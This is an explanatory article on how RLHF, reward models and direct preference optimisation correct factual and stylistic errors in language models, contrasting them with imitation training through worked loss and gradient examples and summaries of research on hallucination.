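# Learning from human preference judgements to correct factual and stylistic errors in text models

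## How text models are trained and what counts as an error

Learning from human preferences trains a text model on people's judgements of which of its outputs are better. A text model, or language model, is a computer program that writes by predicting which piece of text comes next. Developers first train the model to imitate existing text, but the resulting model still makes errors, such as inventing a fact in a fluent sentence or burying a correct answer in padding. Since about 2019, researchers have tried to reduce these errors by showing people several outputs, recording which one they prefer and adjusting the model to produce more outputs of that kind. This is now a standard stage in building chat assistants. Whether it removes false statements as well as it removes awkward ones depends on what people notice when they compare outputs and how the training uses their choices.

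### Tokens, pretraining and supervised fine-tuning

A text model works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with a list of 50,257 tokens. Given some text, the model computes the probability that each token on the list comes next. After "The Nile flows into the", a well-trained model gives "Mediterranean" a high probability and "piano" almost none. To write, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from everything before it, so three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 make a passage with a probability of 0.18. The model therefore defines a probability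 distribution over possible responses to a prompt, the text that the user supplies. Researchers who train models by reward call this distribution the policy.

In pretraining, the developer runs the model over a very large body of text and, at each position, adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next a little more probable. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, write that the model learns syntax and knowledge about the world at this stage, but they describe the result as a completion machine. In ordinary text, an answer may follow a question, but so may more questions from the same exam paper, and a pretrained model can continue either way. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, attributed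 made-up facts and ignored instructions to this mismatch between predicting web text and doing what a user asks.

Supervised fine-tuning is the first remedy. People write good responses to a set of prompts, and the developer continues the same next-token training on those responses. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 training prompts for this stage. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, say that the stage teaches basic instruction-following and the expected style and format. They add that good demonstrations are expensive, and that for a quality such as tone or safety there is often no single correct response to write down. The training also still penalises the model according to how low a probability it gave the example's words, regardless of how much harm a different word would have done.

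### The three steps of RLHF

In reinforcement learning, a system produces an output, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards outputs that earn more. No formula gives the reward for a good summary or a helpful answer, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) learns the reward from people. The version that Ouyang and colleagues used has three steps.

1. The developer fine-tunes a pretrained model on human demonstrations, which gives a starting policy.
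2. The policy writes several responses to the same prompt, and raters, the people hired to judge them, say which is better. Each such judgement is a preference comparison. The developer then trains a second network, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It is usually a language model with a new last layer, which puts out a single score for a response instead of probabilities for the next token.
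3. The policy writes responses to further prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. A penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point, because the reward model is a poor guide to text very unlike the text it was fitted on.

No rater takes part in the third step. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) explained in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which the method descends from, that reinforcement learning can need hundreds or thousands of hours of trials, far more than anyone could pay people to grade. The reward model grades the output in their place, so the policy optimises a prediction of human judgement rather than the judgement itself. Developers can repeat the second and third steps, collecting new comparisons on the improved policy's output. A later method, direct preference optimisation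 (DPO), trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a reward model.

### Factual and stylistic errors

Huang and colleagues illustrate one kind of error with a short passage about the Nile. The passage places the river's origin in the Great Lakes region of central Africa and its end in the Mediterranean. Here is their faulty summary of it, altered a little so that it has a second fault:

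> The Nile, which is a river, rises in the mountain ranges of central Africa and flows into the Mediterranean.

"Mountain ranges" is a factual error, since the passage names the Great Lakes region. Stylistic errors are faults of wording, tone, length or format that don't affect whether the text is true. "Which is a river" is a stylistic error because it is true but useless, and deleting it would improve the summary.

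The factual accuracy of a summary can be checked against its source or against the world. If the summary also said that the Nile passes through Cairo, which the passage does not mention, that statement would be true but unfaithful to the source. If the passage had wrongly said that the Nile flows south, a summary that repeated this would be faithful but false. Work on summarisation mostly measures faithfulness. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), for example, defines a summary's accuracy as the degree to which its statements appear in the original post. Researchers also distinguish contradicting the source, as in the mountain ranges example, from adding something the source cannot confirm, as in the Cairo example.

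An open question comes with no source text, so the answer can only be checked against facts about the world. Huang and colleagues give the example of a response that credits Thomas Edison with the first practical telephone, and another that says the building of the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger", an animal that never existed. Content that a model makes up and presents as fact is usually called hallucination. Faithfulness to a source is easier for a rater to judge. With the Nile passage on the screen, anyone can spot the error about mountain ranges in seconds, while checking the claim about Edison takes knowledge or a search.

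Some errors are neither factual nor stylistic. If a user asks for a Spanish translation of "What is the capital of France?" and the model replies that the capital is Paris, the response is true and well written, but it doesn't translate the question. A summary can also be accurate but omit the main point, so Stiennon and colleagues had raters score coverage separately from accuracy.

Other errors could be classed as either factual or stylistic. Stiennon and colleagues reprint a Reddit post by a young man who wants tips for a first date at the beach and calls himself "really nervous and excited" and, later, "a bit scared". He uses the word "terrified" in his own summary of the post, while the summary from their preference-trained model uses "a bit nervous". One rater could read either phrase as a choice of tone, and another could read it as a misreport of the post. Since the man knows best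 how nervous he was, "terrified" may be true even if it is unfaithful to the post.

How much an error matters depends on what the text is for. Stiennon and colleagues give made-up facts as an example of an important error and the choice among synonyms as an example of an unimportant one. That is a fair rule of thumb, but it doesn't always hold. The difference between "terrified" and "nervous" doesn't matter to a reader offering tips, but it might matter to a doctor reading a summary of a patient's complaints. Swapping "must" for "should" is a small change in a recipe but a large one in a contract. A missing bracket is only a formatting error, but it can stop a program from reading a file.

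No list of penalties for particular words could capture this, since the same substitution is harmless in one sentence and serious in the next. ROUGE, a common automatic score for summaries, illustrates the problem. It counts the wording that a summary shares with a human-written reference, so "mountain ranges" lowers the Nile summary's score very little, and a faithful paraphrase can lower it more. Stiennon and colleagues cite several studies in which ROUGE tracked human judgement poorly. They also wrote that their own models' inventions were low-risk and easy to spot, but that the mistakes of more powerful systems with more important tasks would probably be subtler and more dangerous.

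### Why raters compare instead of scoring

A person who reads two summaries with a purpose in mind can weigh all of this without being able to state the rule they are using. This is a reason to ask people for judgements, but it doesn't explain why they should compare summaries instead of scoring each one. A score out of ten seems to provide more information than a choice between two summaries.

Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent absolute scores. Ziegler and colleagues found the same with text, where raters in early trials struggled to make fine numerical distinctions. Both teams report this as an observation from collecting data, so the evidence is weaker than its influence on the field might suggest. Christiano and colleagues also ran a controlled test, training the reward model on exact scores from the simulator instead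 of comparisons. Comparisons worked much better on simulated robots, probably because the size of the rewards varied so widely, but neither kind of label was consistently better on Atari video games. Because a program supplied the scores, the test is evidence about how well a network learns from each kind of label, but not about how well people produce them.

Comparing answers is also easier than writing them, as Liu and colleagues point out, because a rater can recognise the better of two answers without being able to write either. Reading takes most of a rater's time, so Ziegler and colleagues had raters pick the best of four responses, which spread the time spent reading the prompt over more responses.

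A pairwise comparison records little beyond which answer the rater preferred. Bista (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, warns that such choices may hide how strong a preference is. They also hide the reasons for it. Liu and colleagues reprint a real comparison in which someone asked two models who the president of South Africa was. One replied "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and recommended checking a recent source. The person preferred the second reply. Zuma had left office in 2018, so a rater who cares about truth would be expected to make this choice, but so would one who likes long, courteous answers and does not know who governs South Africa. A reward model fitted to this pair cannot distinguish the two raters. That requires other pairs in which the short answer is the true one and the rater notices.

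### From simulated robots to current models

Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, extended years of earlier work on training systems from human ratings or rankings to deep neural networks and much harder tasks. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the better clip, typically within five seconds. The researchers fitted a reward model to those choices and used it to train the agent, which never had access to the true score. With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on a set of eight simulated robotics tasks, and human raters were usually only slightly less effective than a simulated rater who made no mistakes. Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons, the agent improved on most of them but never got past the first level of Q\*bert. The researchers also taught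 a one-legged robot to do backflips, which nobody had a formula for, with 900 comparisons in under an hour.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, which announced the work, gave safety as the motive, because a hand-written goal that is only roughly right can lead to undesirable or even dangerous behaviour. A learned goal can also be only roughly right. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, their agent for the tennis-like game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and repeated the same volley indefinitely. Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language models in 2019, Stiennon and colleagues focused on summaries in 2020, and Ouyang and colleagues extended it to general instructions in 2022.

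Preference training is now used alongside rewards that a program can check. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, software tests whether a mathematical answer matches the known one or whether code passes its tests, so no rater or reward model is needed. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) calls this the method of choice for eliciting reasoning, and describes its extension to tasks where a model grades responses against a written rubric. Liu and colleagues regard the method as a complement to RLHF, not a replacement, because it applies only where a response can be objectively verified and does not directly capture helpfulness, tone or style. Much of what people ask of text models falls between objectively verifiable tasks and matters of style. Each statement in a biography, for example, is true or false, but no simple program can check them all.

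For open-ended writing, developers still rely on learned preferences. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on this later phase of training, the judge is more often a small network trained to predict human preferences than a person. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, uses an existing public reward model and no new human labels. Some direct human judgement remains at the leading laboratories. Anthropic's September 2026 documentation for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the tasks for which the company engages crowd workers.

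## Why imitation training does not weigh errors by severity

Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning minimise the same quantity, a measure of how improbable the model found the words that a person actually wrote. For a prompt $x$ and a reference response with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, this loss is

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

The loss is zero if the model gives every reference token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as the probability of any of them approaches zero. Papers call it log loss, cross-entropy or negative log-likelihood.

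To reduce the loss, the training program works out how it would respond to a small change in each of the model's internal numbers, then moves each number slightly in the direction that helps. These responses make up the gradient. The model's last layer gives every token $v$ on the list a score $z_v$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}.$$

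At a position where the reference token is $r$, the loss is therefore $-z_r + \ln \sum_u e^{z_u}$, and its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_r} = p_r - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_v} = p_v \quad \text{for every other token } v.$$

Training raises the score of the reference token and lowers the score of every other token in proportion to the probability the model gave it. Any token the writer did not use counts as wrong, regardless of its meaning.

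### A synonym and a wrong year

Suppose one training example reads "The talks began on Monday" and another reads "The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932". The model gives "began" a probability of 0.7 and "started" 0.3 in the first example, and gives "1932" 0.7 and "1923" 0.3 in the second. If each of these is a single token, the numbers are as follows.

| Reference token | Alternative | Loss | Gradient on reference score | Gradient on alternative's score |
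|---|---|---|---|---|
| began (0.7) | started (0.3) | −ln 0.7 = 0.357 | −0.3 | +0.3 |
| 1932 (0.7) | 1923 (0.3) | −ln 0.7 = 0.357 | −0.3 | +0.3 |

Training corrects the false date exactly as strongly as the synonym. If the model had split its probability 0.6 to 0.4 between "began" and "started", the loss for that word would be 0.511, and training would penalize the harmless synonym more than the false date.

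A program that picks tokens at random according to these probabilities would give the wrong year three times in ten. Always picking the most probable token would avoid the mistake here, but not when the wrong year is the most probable. Stiennon and colleagues note that searching for high-probability text often improves quality but can also make the text repetitive.

### When the loss would produce no errors

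Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, was not convinced by the complaint that imitation penalises harmless rewording, because supervised learning works well in practice. One reason it works is that the model trains on many references. If three writers in ten would have put "started", about 30% of references in similar contexts contain it, and each of those raises its score. Averaged over all the references, the gradient on a token's score is the model's probability for that token minus the share of writers who use it there. The gradient is zero when the two are equal, so "started" ends up with a probability of 0.3, while "1923", which no accurate reference contains, falls to zero.

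A model with unlimited capacity and enough accurate demonstrations would make no factual errors, even though its loss has no term for severity. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, accept this but add that matching the distribution of the training text would take a prohibitive amount of data. The missing term matters when the match is imperfect, because the model then misplaces some probability, and the loss does not penalize misplacing it among dates more than misplacing it among synonyms.

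A model can make errors because its capacity is limited. Kalai and colleagues give the example of an old kind of model that predicts each word from only the two before it. Such a model cannot determine whether "was completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind", because "She" or "He" is too far back. If the two cases are equally common, it must get at least half of them wrong. Modern models handle this sentence correctly, and they are limited more by data than by capacity.

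Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on the errors that limited data causes. They turn the text model into a classifier by calling a response valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability, and test the classifier on an even mix of valid responses and random errors. Without prompts, the bound is

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2 \cdot \text{err}_{\text{class}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta,$$

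where err is the share of the model's own output that is erroneous, err$_{\text{class}}$ is the classifier's error rate, and $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of possible valid and erroneous responses. For a birthday there are 364 wrong dates and one right one, so the fraction is tiny. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration: how far the share of the model's own output above the probability threshold differs from the share of real text above it. It also equals the steepness of the loss when someone rescales the probabilities above the threshold. At a minimum the loss is flat, so a model that fits its training text well should have a small $\delta$. It must then make errors wherever valid and invalid statements are hard to tell apart.

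Birthdays are an example because no pattern connects them to names. For such facts, the theorem implies that the error rate can't be much lower than the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved an earlier version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, and the later paper extends it to prompts and to training text that sometimes includes the answer "I don't know". Both proofs assume that the training text has no factual errors.

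The theorem does not make hallucination inevitable, because a model that always replied "I don't know" would never state a falsehood. But that model would fit the training text badly. Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and the reference text gives a date. Spreading its probability evenly over 365 dates gives a loss of ln 365, or about 5.9. Putting 0.99 on "I don't know" and spreading the rest evenly over the dates gives a loss of about 10.5, so this loss penalizes admitting ignorance more than guessing.

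Spelling, unlike birthdays, follows patterns that recur constantly in the training text, and Kalai and colleagues note that language models rarely misspell. The same should hold for grammar, tone and format. Imitation can therefore produce fluent text from an amount of data that leaves many facts unlearned, even though the loss does not favour fluency over truth.

### Poor demonstrations and the model's own text

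Stiennon and colleagues list a second fault of the loss, which is that it rewards a model for giving probability to every human demonstration, including those that contain mistakes. In *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, Kang and Hashimoto (2020) read 300 headlines from Gigaword, a collection of news headlines that researchers use to train summarisers, and found that 35% contained facts missing from the source text. One headline gave Thursday as the day a Microsoft product would be available, though the text named no day. A model can lower its loss on such headlines only by learning to add days that aren't in the text, and it will then add them to other headlines too.

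Headlines that the text did not support had a higher average loss than those it did, 34.3 against 20.5. Because the loss has no upper limit, a few very improbable references can have a large effect on the model. A measure that capped the loss on each example would limit the damage.

The third cause that Stiennon and colleagues give arises when the model writes. During training, the model predicts each token from words that a person wrote, but in use it predicts from its own words, including its mistakes. Once a model has wrongly written that the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1923, a sentence about its centenary in 2023 follows naturally. In a 2023 lecture reported by The Decoder, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman named continuing an earlier mistake as one cause of hallucination. The training loss rarely scores the model on recovering from a mistake, because the reference texts rarely contain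 one.

### Demonstrations of facts the model does not know

Accurate demonstrations may also do harm. Gao (2021) argued in *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated* that a model imitating a better-informed person has to guess what that person knew and then act as if it were sure. Schulman applied the argument to fine-tuning. If the training set contains a question about the title of the Han Solo spin-off film, with the answer "Solo", a model that saw the fact in pretraining learns to report what it knows, while one that didn't learns to give a title even when it doesn't know the answer. The person who wrote the answer can't tell which will happen.

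Goldberg expanded the argument and concluded that questions of fact require reinforcement learning, which gives made-up answers bad scores. A reader objected in a comment on the post that OpenAI's InstructGPT results showed fewer made-up facts after supervised fine-tuning than after RLHF. The argument concerns the effect of one kind of training example, so a better test is to vary the number of those examples and hold everything else constant.

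Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, ran this test on Google's PaLM 2-S. They asked the pretrained model each question 170 times, varying the example questions in the prompt, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never got it right. They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized sets with different shares of unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

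The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When the researchers stopped training at the best point, after five to ten passes through the data, the unknown facts had done almost no harm, because the model had not yet learned most of them. After 50 passes it had learned them all and its other answers were worse. Across all the runs, test accuracy followed a straight line:

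$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3 \, \frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3 \, \frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}.$$

Here $|D|$ is the size of the training set and the two $N$s are the numbers of known and unknown facts that the model has learned from it. Learning an unknown fact lowered accuracy by about as much as learning a known one raised it. When the training set contained only unknown facts, the model's accuracy on questions it had reliably answered before fine-tuning fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% at the end of training.

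Gekhman and colleagues took this as evidence that the model had learned to give answers that its knowledge didn't support, partly because the harm spread to unrelated kinds of question. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the effect on newer models but doubt that explanation. When they trained on equal numbers of known and unknown facts, accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points. It did not fall when they left out the unknown facts.

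Kaplan and colleagues then taught a model the countries of invented places. Some had plausible names, such as "Bergadena", made from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". With a million invented places, the plausible names reduced accuracy on real places by 39 points, while the codes reduced it by at most four. If the harm came from learning to guess, both sets should have done similar damage, because both train the model to answer questions about places it has not seen before. Kaplan and colleagues attribute the difference to interference. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece raises the score of "Greece" for Bergadena and, to a lesser degree, for cities that the model represents in a similar way, such as Milan.

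This is strong evidence about why models lose facts they had. It is weaker evidence about the Han Solo case, which concerns facts the model never had, because Kaplan and colleagues counted only errors on questions the model could answer before. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites earlier work on that case, in which fine-tuned models answered unfamiliar questions by imitating the unfamiliar examples in their training data. Both mechanisms may be at work. In either case, the training loss falls while the model's answers get worse, because each new fact in the training set is correct.

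### Repairs within imitation training

The simplest fix is to change the demonstrations. When Gekhman and colleagues removed facts the model didn't know, long training did little harm, and accuracy at the best stopping point barely fell. But sorting the known facts from the unknown took more than 15 million runs of the model for short questions with one right answer, and paragraphs would be harder to sort. Training the model on its own answers, as the FLAME experiments did, is another way to stay within what it knows.

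Gekhman and colleagues also kept the unknown questions but changed their answers to "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, while the ordinary model answered everything and got 43.0% right. Out of 100 questions, that is about 36 right and 22 wrong, against 43 right and 57 wrong. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", so the ordinary model would score higher on most of them. They propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. If each error lost one point, the model trained to say "I don't know" would score about 14 and the ordinary model about −14.

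Kaplan and colleagues kept the demonstrations unchanged and added a penalty for moving away from the model's own earlier output probabilities. This reduced the loss of known facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned the new ones. On ordinary instruction data, accuracy on known facts fell by 1.7 points from its peak instead of 7.4. The penalty protects what the model already knew, but it does not weigh errors by severity.

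Loss truncation ignores the references to which the model assigns the lowest probability. Kang and Hashimoto first train on everything, then keep a running estimate of the losses and skip the examples above a cut-off. For the headlines, they skipped 60% of the data. Raters scored how much of each headline the article supported. The resulting model got 3.79, compared with 3.51 for the best ordinary method and 3.63 for the human-written headlines, about a third of which contained unsupported facts. Part of the gain may come from sampling many headlines and keeping one from the most probable tenth, which also made the output much less varied. The method relies on invented facts being improbable, but true and surprising facts also have a high loss, so truncation would discard them too.

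Two other changes put severity into the loss directly. Unlikelihood training, which Welleck and colleagues proposed in 2019 to reduce repetition, adds a penalty of $-\ln(1 - p_v)$ for each token $v$ on a list of unwanted ones. If "1923" is on the list and "started" is not, the loss in the bridge example doubles to 0.713, as does the pressure on the wrong year, while the loss in the other example stays at 0.357. But someone has to supply the list for every sentence, because a demonstration shows only what to write. Goldberg likewise says that supervised learning offers only positive feedback.

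Token weighting multiplies the loss at each position by a chosen number. With a weight of 5 on dates, the wrong year would have a loss of 1.78. This works best where the important tokens are easy to find. Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) train models to label patients' messages in a fixed format, where one wrong label can spoil an otherwise correct record. They weight labels and quoted passages between 1.5 and 3, and brackets at zero. Their method also uses preference pairs, but the component that helped most was a weighted likelihood term on tokens to which the model assigned low probability. The full method raised the score for the main labels from 77.0 to 81.4 on the smallest model and from 83.8 to 84.4 on the largest.

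In ordinary prose, weighting a token position can mark the year as important, but it can't make 1832 a worse answer than 1931, because the gradient within that position still depends only on each token's probability. Finer corrections need examples of what the model gets wrong. *BALTO* (2026), a reinforcement-learning method, finds false claims in a model's own responses and penalises only the tokens responsible, such as an incorrect date. *GAW-PO* (2026) compares a rejected response with a preferred one, and gives the word "acid" a large weight where it is an error and a small one where it is correct. This comparison isn't possible with a set of good demonstrations, which contains no rejected responses.

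## What preference learning optimises instead

To learn from preference comparisons, developers need a model of how people choose, a way to turn those choices into a reward for each response, and a rule for how far the policy may change to increase that reward.

### Turning choices into a reward

Suppose every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a reward $r(x, y)$, a number for how good raters find it. Nobody can observe this number directly. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects it to choices by assuming that a rater picks each of two responses with a probability proportional to $e^r$:

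$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}.$$

The symbol $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards of the two responses. If the rewards are equal, raters choose each response half the time. If they differ by 1, raters choose the higher-reward response 73% of the time, and if they differ by 3, 95% of the time. Conversely, if a share $q$ of raters prefer the first response, the difference $r_1 - r_2$ is $\ln \frac{q}{1-q}$.

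To fit the reward model, developers minimise the average of

$$L_{\text{RM}} = -\ln \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big),$$

where $y_w$ is the response the rater preferred and $y_l$ the one they rejected. A model that scores both equally has a loss of 0.693. A gap of 3 in the right direction reduces it to 0.049, and the same gap in the wrong direction raises it to 3.049. Ziegler and colleagues, whose raters picked the best of four, used the version $-\ln \big(e^{r_b} / \sum_i e^{r_i}\big)$, where $b$ is the chosen response. This is the imitation loss with whole responses in place of tokens.

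If many raters judge the same pair, the average gradient of the loss with respect to the gap between the two rewards is the share of raters the model predicts will prefer the first response minus the share who did. Training stops changing the gap when these shares are equal. The reward model therefore learns how bad an error is only from how often people reject responses that contain it.

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) points out that most datasets hold only one comparison for each pair. The share of raters who prefer one response to the other is therefore unknown for any single pair, and the network has to estimate it from similar pairs. The comparisons also determine only differences in reward, since adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt changes none of the probabilities. Stiennon and colleagues chose to set the average score of the human-written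 summaries to zero. The scores don't show whether a response is true, and when a rater compares two false answers, one is still recorded as the better answer.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

The next step is to find a policy $\pi$ that earns a high reward without moving far from the starting policy $\pi_0$. The usual measure of distance is the KL divergence,

$$\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)},$$

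which is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. RLHF maximises the expected reward minus $\beta$ times this divergence:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x, y) - \beta \, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

A large $\beta$ heavily penalises the policy for moving away from the original model. This penalty keeps the text within the range where the reward model is reasonably accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto one high-scoring response. Ziegler and colleagues also relied on it to keep the text coherent when their raters were judging only style. Experiments are needed to determine how well it protects against a faulty reward.

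The objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive in a few lines. Define a new distribution

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x, y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x).$$

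Substituting this for the reward in $J$ makes the $\pi_0$ terms cancel:

$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z(x) - \beta \, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is largest when the divergence is zero, so the best policy is $\pi^*$ itself. It multiplies the starting probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. For two responses $a$ and $b$, the rescaling drops out:

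$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)} \, e^{(r(a) - r(b))/\beta}.$$

We can apply this to the sentences about the talks and the Sydney Harbour Bridge by treating each as a response that differs from its alternative in one word, and setting $\beta = 1$. If 55% of raters prefer "began" to "started", the reward gap is 0.2. The odds of "started" fall from 0.3/0.7, or 0.429, to 0.429 × 0.819 = 0.351, which is a probability of 0.26. If 95% prefer "1932" to "1923", the gap is about 3, and the odds of the wrong year fall to 0.429 × 0.050 = 0.021, a probability of 0.02. Imitation penalised both alternatives equally, whereas preference training nearly eliminates the wrong year and only slightly reduces the probability of "started".

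Because the solution multiplies the starting probabilities, it favours responses the model was already likely to write. If the starting policy gave the true year only one time in a thousand, a gap of 3 would raise that to about one in fifty. A smaller $\beta$ would raise it further in theory, but the training algorithm can only reward responses that the policy actually writes. In the survey *Large Language Model Post-Training*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this kind of change reshaping. They distinguish it from training that makes new behaviour reachable, for which they consider outside examples better suited. Preference learning can make a model more likely to give a date it has partly learned, but it is a poor way to teach the model a new date.

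### One score for a whole response

The formula for $\pi^*$ is no recipe for writing text, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. RLHF approaches the solution by trial and error instead. After each scored response, REINFORCE, the simplest algorithm, changes the policy's parameters in the direction

$$\big(R(x, y) - \bar{R}\big)\, \nabla \ln \pi(y \mid x),$$

where $R$ is the reward after the KL penalty and $\bar{R}$ is an average reward. Responses that score above average become more probable and the others less so. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm that Stiennon and colleagues used, is a more cautious version that limits the size of each step.

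The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so REINFORCE multiplies every token's log-probability by the same number. If a biography has nine true sentences and one false one, and its score is below average, the update makes all ten less probable. Stiennon and colleagues' reward model likewise scored only finished summaries.

Training on many samples can solve this problem, since a true sentence will appear in good responses as well as bad ones, but the number needed is large. Suppose a biography makes ten statements, each with a 30% chance of being wrong, and each mistake lowers the score by one point. For any one statement, the other nine typically move the score by about 1.4 points from one sample to the next, which is more than the one point that statement can change. PPO reduces this noise by using another network to predict the final score from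 the text so far, and it penalises a token more if the prediction drops after it. Asking raters to mark individual sentences is a more direct remedy.

A single score for a whole response also rewards mistakes in a response that raters prefer for other reasons. If a rater prefers the more detailed of two biographies despite a wrong date, training on that comparison makes the wrong date more likely, along with the rest of the biography.

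### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the expression for the reward in terms of $\pi^*$ makes a separate reward model unnecessary. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the term $\beta \ln Z(x)$, the one nobody can compute, cancels. Putting the rest into the reward-model loss, with the policy being trained in place of $\pi^*$, gives the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO):

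$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

The policy thus serves as its own reward model. Its implied reward for a response is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of the response's current probability to its probability before training. At the start of training, the gap between two responses' implied rewards is zero and the loss is 0.693. In the bridge example, training is complete when the probability of "1932" has risen from 0.7 to 0.979 and that of "1923" has fallen from 0.3 to 0.021, because ln(0.979/0.7) − ln(0.021/0.3) is 3.0, the gap that matches the raters' choices. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, DPO and RLHF produce the same policy.

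The gradient raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, both multiplied by $\beta$ and by the probability of the wrong choice under the policy's implied rewards. A pair that the policy already orders correctly by a reward gap of 3 gets a weight of 0.05, and a pair it orders wrongly by the same gap gets 0.95. When Rafailov and colleagues raised one log-probability and lowered the other without this weight, a form of unlikelihood training, the model summarised a Reddit post by repeating the word "when".

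DPO has the same problem as a single score for the whole response, because it weights every token in the preferred response equally. Its loss also depends only on the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities, so it can fall while both responses become less probable, provided the rejected one's probability falls by a larger factor.

### Comparing the model's own samples

A comparison gives information about an error only if one response contains it and the other does not. If a policy gives the wrong year 30% of the time, 42% of its response pairs will differ in this way. If it gives the wrong year one time in a thousand, only about one pair in 500 will. Sampling from the policy therefore concentrates raters' effort on mistakes that the model makes often but not always. Text by other authors contains different mistakes, and Zhao and colleagues warn that training on it may fail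 to correct errors that arise only when the model continues from its own words.

*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) compared training methods on small artificial problems and on full chat models. Methods that drew fresh samples from the policy, or that lowered the probability of bad responses, generally did better than methods that only raised the probability of good responses from a fixed set. The two benefits were complementary. However, ordinary supervised training could work well when the best responses were already likely under the starting policy. The fresh samples were scored by a reward model fitted to the same comparisons, so the gain did not come from additional human judgements. Fresh samples therefore help only with errors that the reward model can detect.

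Standard DPO does not sample new responses during training. Its pairs may come from the starting policy or from a public dataset of other models' responses. In *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference tuning across languages, training one model on pairs from another raised scores by at most 1.7 points and often left them flat or slightly lower. DPO on the model's own responses did better in 10 of 14 settings.

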